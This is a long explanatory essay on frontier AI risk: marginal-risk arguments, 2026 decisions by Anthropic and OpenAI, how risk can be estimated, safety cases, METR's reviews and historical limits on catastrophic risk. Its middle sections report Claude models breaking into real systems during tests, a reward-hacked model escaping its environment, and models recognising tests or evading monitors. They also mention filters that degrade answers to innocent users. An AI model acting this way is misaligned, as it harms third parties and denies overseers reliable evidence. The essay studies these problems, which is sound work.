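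The example assumes that the other two companies carry on as before. If the careful company's departure made the race slow and calm enough to cut the others' risk by more than a fifth, the total would fall below 1.2% and stopping would be the safer choice. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the company itself drives the race. A minor developer could plausibly say that its absence would change nothing, but Anthropic would find that harder to say because it has some of the world's most capable models. Thezvi believes that rivals copy Anthropic's models' outputs, that its success attracts investment to the field, and that OpenAI in particular pushes harder when it is behind.

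Another objection is that every company can make the same argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that since April 2025 OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but they fit awkwardly with Altman's remark at Dreamforce that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do. If two companies may each relax their safeguards because the other has, both can end up with weak safeguards without breaking their own rules.

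The baseline also moves. Each new model becomes part of the risk against which companies measure the next one. If every release adds only 5% to the existing risk, the total almost doubles after 14 releases:

1.05^14 ≈ 1.98

Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to rely on marginal risk without disclosing it, but they don't stop total risk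 from rising.

Perhaps the most telling objection comes from Williams and Freund, who argue that if no company can realistically act alone, the remedy is a rule that binds them all, and Anthropic should press harder for one. Anthropic's policy does say that outside bodies should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and the company has supported some legislation. But they think it does less than its own reasoning calls for, though they acknowledge that the political climate is difficult. OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it suggested in a post that developers should have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared thresholds, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold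 should be or how a company would pass it.

Williams and Freund assessed version 3.0 for the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance institute, though the views are their own. Their view was "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it thought would be harmful. It could keep the promise and use the exception in the footnote, which would tempt it to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and say so, which is the option they prefer.

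They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so losing the promise to do so matters less to them, but they still expect the change to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause would have been a credible public warning. A report that admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead would alarm far fewer people. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing a model above a certain level of ability.

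Their preference for honesty is reasonable, because a promise that nobody expects a company to keep gives the public false comfort. But admitting that a limit is weak doesn't strengthen it, and the three options compare differently if a pause has smaller downsides than Anthropic feared.

### What the companies have done

Decisions made in 2026 provide some evidence, and the first was more cautious than the written rules required. In April, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at hacking. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a different danger, that the model might act against its developers' intentions, and rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic still withheld Mythos from the public over safety concerns and gave it only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, as reported in Axios'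 *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). It wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

Hacking is not among the categories in Anthropic's policy. The 2025 version listed it as an ability to watch, but version 3.0 dropped it, perhaps because the company doubted that it would lead to a catastrophe. No threshold therefore required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and the company did so on its own judgement. That decision counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also shows how much currently depends on who is in charge.

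Restricting access did not remove the risk. A few contractors found a way to use Mythos Preview without restrictions. Anthropic checked the records of their conversations and concluded that the danger was low. Outside researchers disagreed about how dangerous the model was. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but showed no clear practical gain in finding them.

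Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. The model still had the dangerous ability, but Anthropic had decided that the safeguards made the remaining risk low enough. Thezvi describes the filters on biology as "draconian", and honest users, such as a student with an innocent question, may get worse answers because of them.

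The August Risk Report revealed an internal system that Anthropic calls "Model 2" and that is somewhat more capable than the models on sale. Anthropic has no plan to release it but is not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The model may be too dangerous to release, or too specialised, since Anthropic built it for internal work. Withholding it prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't prevent theft. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's security standard still doesn't aim to stop attacks by governments.

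OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened the closed environments in which models train and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be the first to reach the company's Critical level for hacking. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold and smaller runs were continuing.

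OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released versions of Astra to the public.

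Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time of the pause, because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. Risk management usually sets limits in advance so that companies don't change them just as a product reaches them. OpenAI had at least tightened its safeguards first, and in 2023 it could hardly have foreseen how these models would behave in training.

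The pause is weak evidence against the strongest form of the marginal risk argument. OpenAI stopped part of its work on its own for two weeks, and it is still among the leading companies. But two weeks is short, and OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. A year-long pause might have very different effects, and nobody has tried one.

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the article, both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The article gave no figure for how many employees held each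 view, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, but it is better evidence that people who know the models well disagree about what is acceptable.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use protects the public from misuse by customers, but it gives the most capable and least understood models to the people who build the next ones, and gives the public little chance to see what goes wrong.

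## Can the risk of a new AI model be measured well enough to judge it?

Employees who know the strongest AI models well disagree about whether they are safe to release, and part of the disagreement is about how large the risk is. A limit such as HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year could help settle it, but only if someone can estimate the risk.

### Why older methods transfer poorly

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at a summit in Paris. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that participants saw two main obstacles to copying those industries' numerical limits on risk. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to say what might go wrong. Others objected that nuclear power was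 also new when engineers first discussed limits for it.

The objection is partly right. In 1975 American researchers published a detailed estimate of the risk of a reactor meltdown, although meltdowns had been far too rare to count. They used records of how often pumps and valves failed, and calculated which combinations of failures would damage the core. But a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to assign failure rates to them.

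Misuse adds a difficulty that engineers seldom face, because attackers look for the weakest point and try again. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests in testing. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-100 chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 attempts will very probably succeed at least once:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The attacker can then publish the wording that worked. Until the company fixes the filter, it may stop almost nobody who copies that wording. The company can also ban accounts that keep trying. The 99% figure is accurate for the test, but the rate after release depends on how attackers and the company respond to each other.

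Risk standards usually start from a product's intended use. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing AI standards mainly address systems with a narrow purpose. Developers of a general-purpose model also have to consider uses they never intended, and what the model can do depends on the instructions and tools that customers give it. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Some of the gaps Ziosi and colleagues describe need new science, but others exist only because companies don't do what experts already agree they should.

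A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. In the limitations of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Thezvi thinks test recognition would undermine the results far more if a model really were dangerous, presumably because such a model would have the most to gain from behaving well. The rule of three doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that the tests resemble real use.

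Other tests have become too easy. Axios quotes Anthropic as admitting that its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models' abilities. As a result, the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments.

### Putting numbers on misuse

People can still estimate the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough, disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement are normal in risk management, and unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. NASA had no large statistical trials, but some engineers had warned against launching. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually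 lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

Researchers have started to build such estimates for AI from chains of smaller ones. In December 2025, a team led by SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps, then estimates how much AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and the damage they do. Experts estimated each quantity from an AI model's scores on hacking tests, and a computer simulation combined their estimates. The team also used language models in place of some of the experts, which is inexpensive but hard to validate. Anthropic's 2026 estimate for unprecedented biological weapons is a simpler chain of the same kind.

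An invented example shows how much such a chain can establish. Suppose analysts want to know how many long blackouts hackers will cause in a year with the help of a certain AI model:

- 20 groups try to break into a power company's network.
- 1 in 10 of them gets in.
- 1 in 10 of those that get in reaches the equipment that controls the supply.
- 1 in 20 of those that reach the equipment causes a long blackout.

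20 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/100

The analysts therefore expect one blackout in 100 years. If each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3^4, or 81, if all four are wrong in the same direction. The true rate could then be anything from one blackout in about 15 months to one in 8,100 years.

If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. The factor of 3 then grows with the square root of the number of steps:

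3^√4 = 3^2 = 9

The likely range is then from one blackout in about 11 years to one in 900 years. If the limit were one in 1,000 years, the AI model would fail at both ends of this range, so even a very uncertain estimate could be enough to judge it. But the narrower range depends on the errors being independent. Analysts who underestimate the model's hacking skill at one step probably underestimate it at others too, which makes the range closer to the wider one.

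Analysts can often estimate how much a model changes a risk better than they can estimate the total risk. If the AI model doubles the hackers' chance of success at two of the steps, it multiplies the risk by four, however many groups there are. A company might measure the change in success rates fairly well by comparing people who attempt the steps with and without the model. But it couldn't tell how many blackouts the model adds without knowing how many would have happened anyway.

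This method suits cybercrime better than most dangers, because police and insurers have years of records. The experts in Paris warned against applying one standard to every kind of risk when the evidence varies so much. They also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. For instance, the chain above counts a blackout in a mild spring as the same harm as one in a freezing winter.

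### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem as physicists prepared to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had argued that this would not happen, but Ord and his colleagues pointed out that any such argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound.

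Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The whole probability of disaster is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure that a safety report gives. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument has a serious flaw. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a risk of 1 in 10,000:

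P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the one in a billion given in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so refining the report's figure would barely change the total.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems realistic and may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true share of flawed papers is probably higher. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

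An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations. All three have to be right, so their chances of being right multiply. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model a 95% chance of applying it properly, and the calculations a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are right is about 90%.

One objection is that a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated. This would be a good reply if the report had put the risk at 50%, but the true risk can be much further above one in a billion than below it. Another objection is that any argument may be flawed, so no amount of work could make people safe enough. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps a lot. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in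 a million. With the same figures as before, the total risk falls to about 1.1 in a billion.

The collider's defenders had two such arguments. According to standard theory, any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. Even if that theory is wrong, cosmic rays with higher energies than the collider's have been hitting stars and planets for billions of years without destroying them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. It is hard to believe that any human argument is reliable enough to justify that number, but the cosmic-ray evidence is still a very good reason not to worry.

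AI developers have nothing like cosmic rays, because nature has never run the experiment for them. Their arguments are also younger than those of particle physics, so a 1-in-10 chance of a serious flaw may be generous. Suppose a company says that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and a flawed argument would leave a risk of 1 in 100:

1/10,000 × 0.9 + 1/100 × 0.1 ≈ 1/900

The risk is now eleven times as high as the company says. The 1 in 100 is a guess, and a critic could raise it to make the total look as alarming as they liked. The formula is most useful for showing which guess matters, so that people can debate it.

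### Why Anthropic raised its rating

Anthropic made a similar adjustment in August 2026, using verbal ratings instead of numbers. According to thezvi, the arguments in Anthropic's Risk Report implied that the risk from misalignment was "very low", but the company raised its final rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

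The report assesses how likely several kinds of misalignment are, how much harm each would do, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to stop. Much of this assessment depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the company's monitoring without leaving signs. If that is right, the absence of any sign of plotting is good evidence that there is none. But Anthropic acknowledges that many of the report's other claims also fail if this one is wrong. The report's eight main claims therefore don't protect each other from error the way the two arguments about the collider do.

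On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the models connected. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that public models have, as is normal when measuring what a model can do.

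Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two failings in the models. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic added that its own false statement about internet access may have confused the models. Besides the problem of models recognising tests, there is therefore a risk that a model will mistake the real world for a test and do real damage.

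In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the tests behind the July disclosure, Anthropic had found three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about 1 in 47,000. The models and tasks differed, so the two rates don't contradict each other, but neither reliably indicates how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

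Anthropic's first search had also missed some transcripts. In August it discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused a fourth such incident in January 2026. The company didn't know about this incident when it published its February Risk Report, which rated the risk of sabotage by models up to Opus 4.6 as very low. It has since scanned about 481 million transcripts, asked Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

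The wider search is reassuring about obvious break-ins, though it relied partly on Claude to judge Claude's behavior. Thezvi asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice a misaligned model, given that it began looking for these incidents only after OpenAI reported one of its own. The incidents are weak evidence that a catastrophe is near, since recklessness in a test is very different from a hidden plan. They are stronger evidence that Anthropic knew less about its models than it thought, which is a good reason to raise a risk rating that depends on noticing problems. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives monitors less evidence to work with.

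### What METR's reviewers found

In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already done too well on most of the relevant automated tests for them to show that it couldn't, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR, an evaluation group, found the report's evidence on automated research inadequate.

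METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer to the most important question in a survey of Anthropic employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have given the same answer, so even 16 such answers can't show that a risk is very low. The survey also said that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged employees towards reassuring answers.

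Five employees gave a less reassuring answer at first. Anthropic then asked those five what they meant, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only on the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected the company to correct the wording.

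The reviewers also found a gap in the reasoning because Anthropic had considered only whether AI could take over research completely. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is why Ord's formula has a separate term for the risk that remains if the argument fails. METR's own tests supported the conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. But most of this outside evidence came after release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

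The August report fared somewhat better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Experts can agree that a risk is low and still disagree about whether a company should treat its models as more dangerous.

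### Safety cases for AI

A safety case could make such disagreements easier to find, because it connects each claim to the argument and evidence behind it. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and since 2024 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have been sketching them for AI. Some sketches use an inability argument, that the model isn't skilled enough to cause the harm in question. Others use a control argument, that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried. The inability argument is simpler, but it becomes harder to make as models improve.

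Safety engineers have criticized this work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object mainly that AI researchers tend to write the safety case after building the model, so the case amounts to saying that the model is safe because nobody has found anything wrong with it. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests only confirm its safety.

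They also found weaknesses in the arguments. One sketch uses only test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why those results would justify the claim. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, which would make them less flexible. Some AI researchers recommend a separate "risk case" to argue that a system is dangerous, but Feakins and colleagues say that the British defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, which Haddon-Cave had favoured.

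Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection, which is that asking developers to argue for safety distorts their thinking. He thinks they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to safety cases written at the end. Their reply addresses the need for evidence but not the distorted thinking, since the Nimrod team had decades of evidence and still read it as proof of what they already believed.

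Their main criticism is persuasive, and Anthropic's research supports it. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises from its real training material, which let the model earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its closed environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several public models, misbehaved less. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of its training exercises. A safety case that began with the finished model would omit this evidence.

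An aircraft engineer can usually explain why a thicker turbine blade is stronger, but nobody can yet predict in detail how a change in training will affect an AI model's behaviour. Until someone can, a safety case that covers the whole of development will still have to rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

### Can anyone check a verbal rating?

In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

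Defining risk terms numerically would solve this part of the problem. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a probability of up to 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5–20%, and both publish their scales. If an AI company defined "low" in the same way, readers could at least see what it was claiming and compare one report with the next.

Even so, events would rarely prove the rating wrong. As with Factory B, ten years without a catastrophe would barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100.

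The claims on which a rating depends are easier to check than the rating itself. Outsiders could hide staged examples of misbehaviour among a company's records and count how many its monitors catch. The company could also publish forecasts of smaller incidents. If it gave each of 20 unrelated incidents a 5% chance of happening in the next six months, it should expect about one of them. If those forecasts were right, the chance of four or more happening would be less than 2%, so the company would then have good reason to doubt its understanding of its models. Accurate forecasts of small incidents would still not show that the company could forecast something that has never happened.

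Such checks require access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block the review, though it removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company began giving METR's researchers the same system access as its employees. For METR's November review, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing.

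The public has to take more on trust. Anthropic assured Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the three incidents it disclosed in July. Casar's office objected in a follow-up letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold them, since records of successful break-ins could help other attackers. It could still let independent testers rerun the tasks in a sealed environment with the safeguards on, and publish how often the models still broke in.

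## Is any chance of a global catastrophe acceptable?

British regulators treat a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable for one person. If everybody in the world faced such a risk separately, about 8,000 people would die of it each year and the rest would carry on. Now suppose that there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of a single disaster that kills everyone:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths a year

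Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths. But in the second case the deaths would all come at once, and nobody would be left to work out what went wrong.

### Why trial and error fails

People can't learn to prevent extinction by trial and error, because nobody would survive the error. Aviation regulators derived their limit of one in a billion from past crashes, but there are no past human extinctions to derive a limit from. Humanity's survival so far is even weaker evidence of safety than Factory B's clean record, because anyone able to study human history will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was. People can still learn from smaller accidents with the same causes, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, provided that one happens first.

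A yearly risk also accumulates. If the yearly chance of extinction stays at 1 in 1,000, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. If it stays at 1 in a million, humanity can expect to last about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species survives.

Existing limits on large accidents suggest how strict a limit on extinction might be. HSE's starting point for industrial sites is that an accident that kills 50 people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If deadlier accidents must be proportionally rarer, one that kills 8 billion people should happen no more than once in 800 billion years. HSE never meant its limit to apply to accidents that large, and physicists who have considered the question used very different figures.

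### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, physicists designing the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analysed the problem and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They admitted a "distant probability" that it might do so in some more complicated way, and recommended further work, but they didn't estimate the risk.

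A famous estimate comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, for which the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to her account, as given by Kent (2003) in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also describes three in a million as the limit for going ahead. But Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

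Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, rejected any such number. After a letter in a scientific journal repeated it in 1975, he replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. When Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

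The three-in-a-million figure is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the test was, but it is better evidence of what Compton thought acceptable, since he apparently never corrected Buck's article. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so his limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing perhaps 30,000 people a day, so a bomb that ended it six hours sooner would have made up for that risk, counting only people alive then. Compton may not have reasoned this way, since Buck also quotes him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

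Bethe had good reason to say "impossible", because the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise. But bomb designers were sometimes wrong. They expected the American Castle Bravo test in 1954 to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

### A collider and 120 expected deaths

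Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, examined the question of acceptable risk after a scare about another experiment. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start colliding gold nuclei at very high energies, and some people feared this might create a "killer strangelet", a particle of an unknown kind of matter that would convert everything it touched into the same matter until it had consumed the Earth.

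Theory gave strong reasons to think this could not happen. Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in space, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. The Moon has survived them for 4.5 billion years, and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. From the stars, one group calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by the world's population at the time:

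6,000,000,000 × 2/100,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

He doubted that any government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so this evidence alone should not have reassured anyone. The other group's most cautious assumptions allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, that group had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

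The group that studied the stars had added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, or 50 million runs of ten years each. If each run had a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, the chance of destroying it at some point would be about 63%. Kent said that the figures were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. He objected that physicists had called the limits safe without asking what "safe" should mean.

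His own answer started from British rules on radioactive waste. By his reading, these did not accept a yearly chance above one in a million of an accident that would kill about five people. Keeping the expected deaths the same for an accident that kills everyone gives:

(1/1,000,000 × 5) ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^−15 a year

That is one in a million billion. Kent then counted future lives. If 10 billion people live at any one time, for 100 years each, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent about 10^17 lives. Including them lowers the limit to 10^−22.

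Critics told Kent that he had left out the benefits of research, and he partly agreed. The waste rules are also among the strictest safety standards, and a society that applied them to every activity would do very little. No one could show that a new experiment meets a limit of 10^−22, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger.

Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent found this unconvincing, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally. His practical advice has held up better than his numbers. He wanted limits on acceptable risk to be agreed before an experiment, and safety reviews to include experts with no stake in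 it.

### How much risk greater wealth could justify

Supporters of advanced AI, unlike those of a collider, expect enormous practical benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs those benefits against the risk of extinction. He supposes that AI makes everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) grow by 10% a year, but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. He chose such fast growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and describes his risk figures as "completely made up". His aim is to show what determines whether the risk is worth taking.

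In the United States, people's own choices about risk suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. One more year of AI then compares like this:

- Gain: 10% more consumption
- Loss: 1% chance of extinction × 6 = 6% of consumption

Developing AI is worth the risk at first, but people have more to lose by dying as they grow richer. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and development should stop. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, which exceeds the gain, so development should never begin.

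When society should stop running the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists express with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

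Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start instead of a risk every year. These are the highest chances of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited wealth, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

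Unlimited wealth adds little to the value of a life when γ is 2. On Jones's scale, being dead scores 0, an average American life today scores 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Wealth could therefore justify at most a 1-in-7 risk. Ordinary economic growth would eventually produce about half of that gain, so the maximum falls to 1 in 14, or about 7%.

This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and makes a risk of more than 25% acceptable even when γ is 3. Whether AI could justify a large risk therefore depends much more on its medical benefits than on its financial ones.

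The ceiling also implies that a far larger gamble would be justified for poor people. By the same formula, someone living on a fifth of the American average scores only 2, and unlimited wealth would raise that to 7. Jones points out that people on low incomes should therefore be more willing to take such risks. But he assumes that everybody shares in the gains, and nothing guarantees that the owners of AI companies would share them with poor people.

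In Jones's model, concern for future generations makes the acceptable risk smaller only if AI doesn't change the death rate. With γ at 3 and unlimited wealth, giving the future much more weight then lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

That result depends on the assumption that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine could halve it within a century or two, someone who cared about the very long run would wait. Jones acknowledges that he also leaves out safety research and the option of delay. He adds that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the extinction risk is much worse.

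### Whose lives count?

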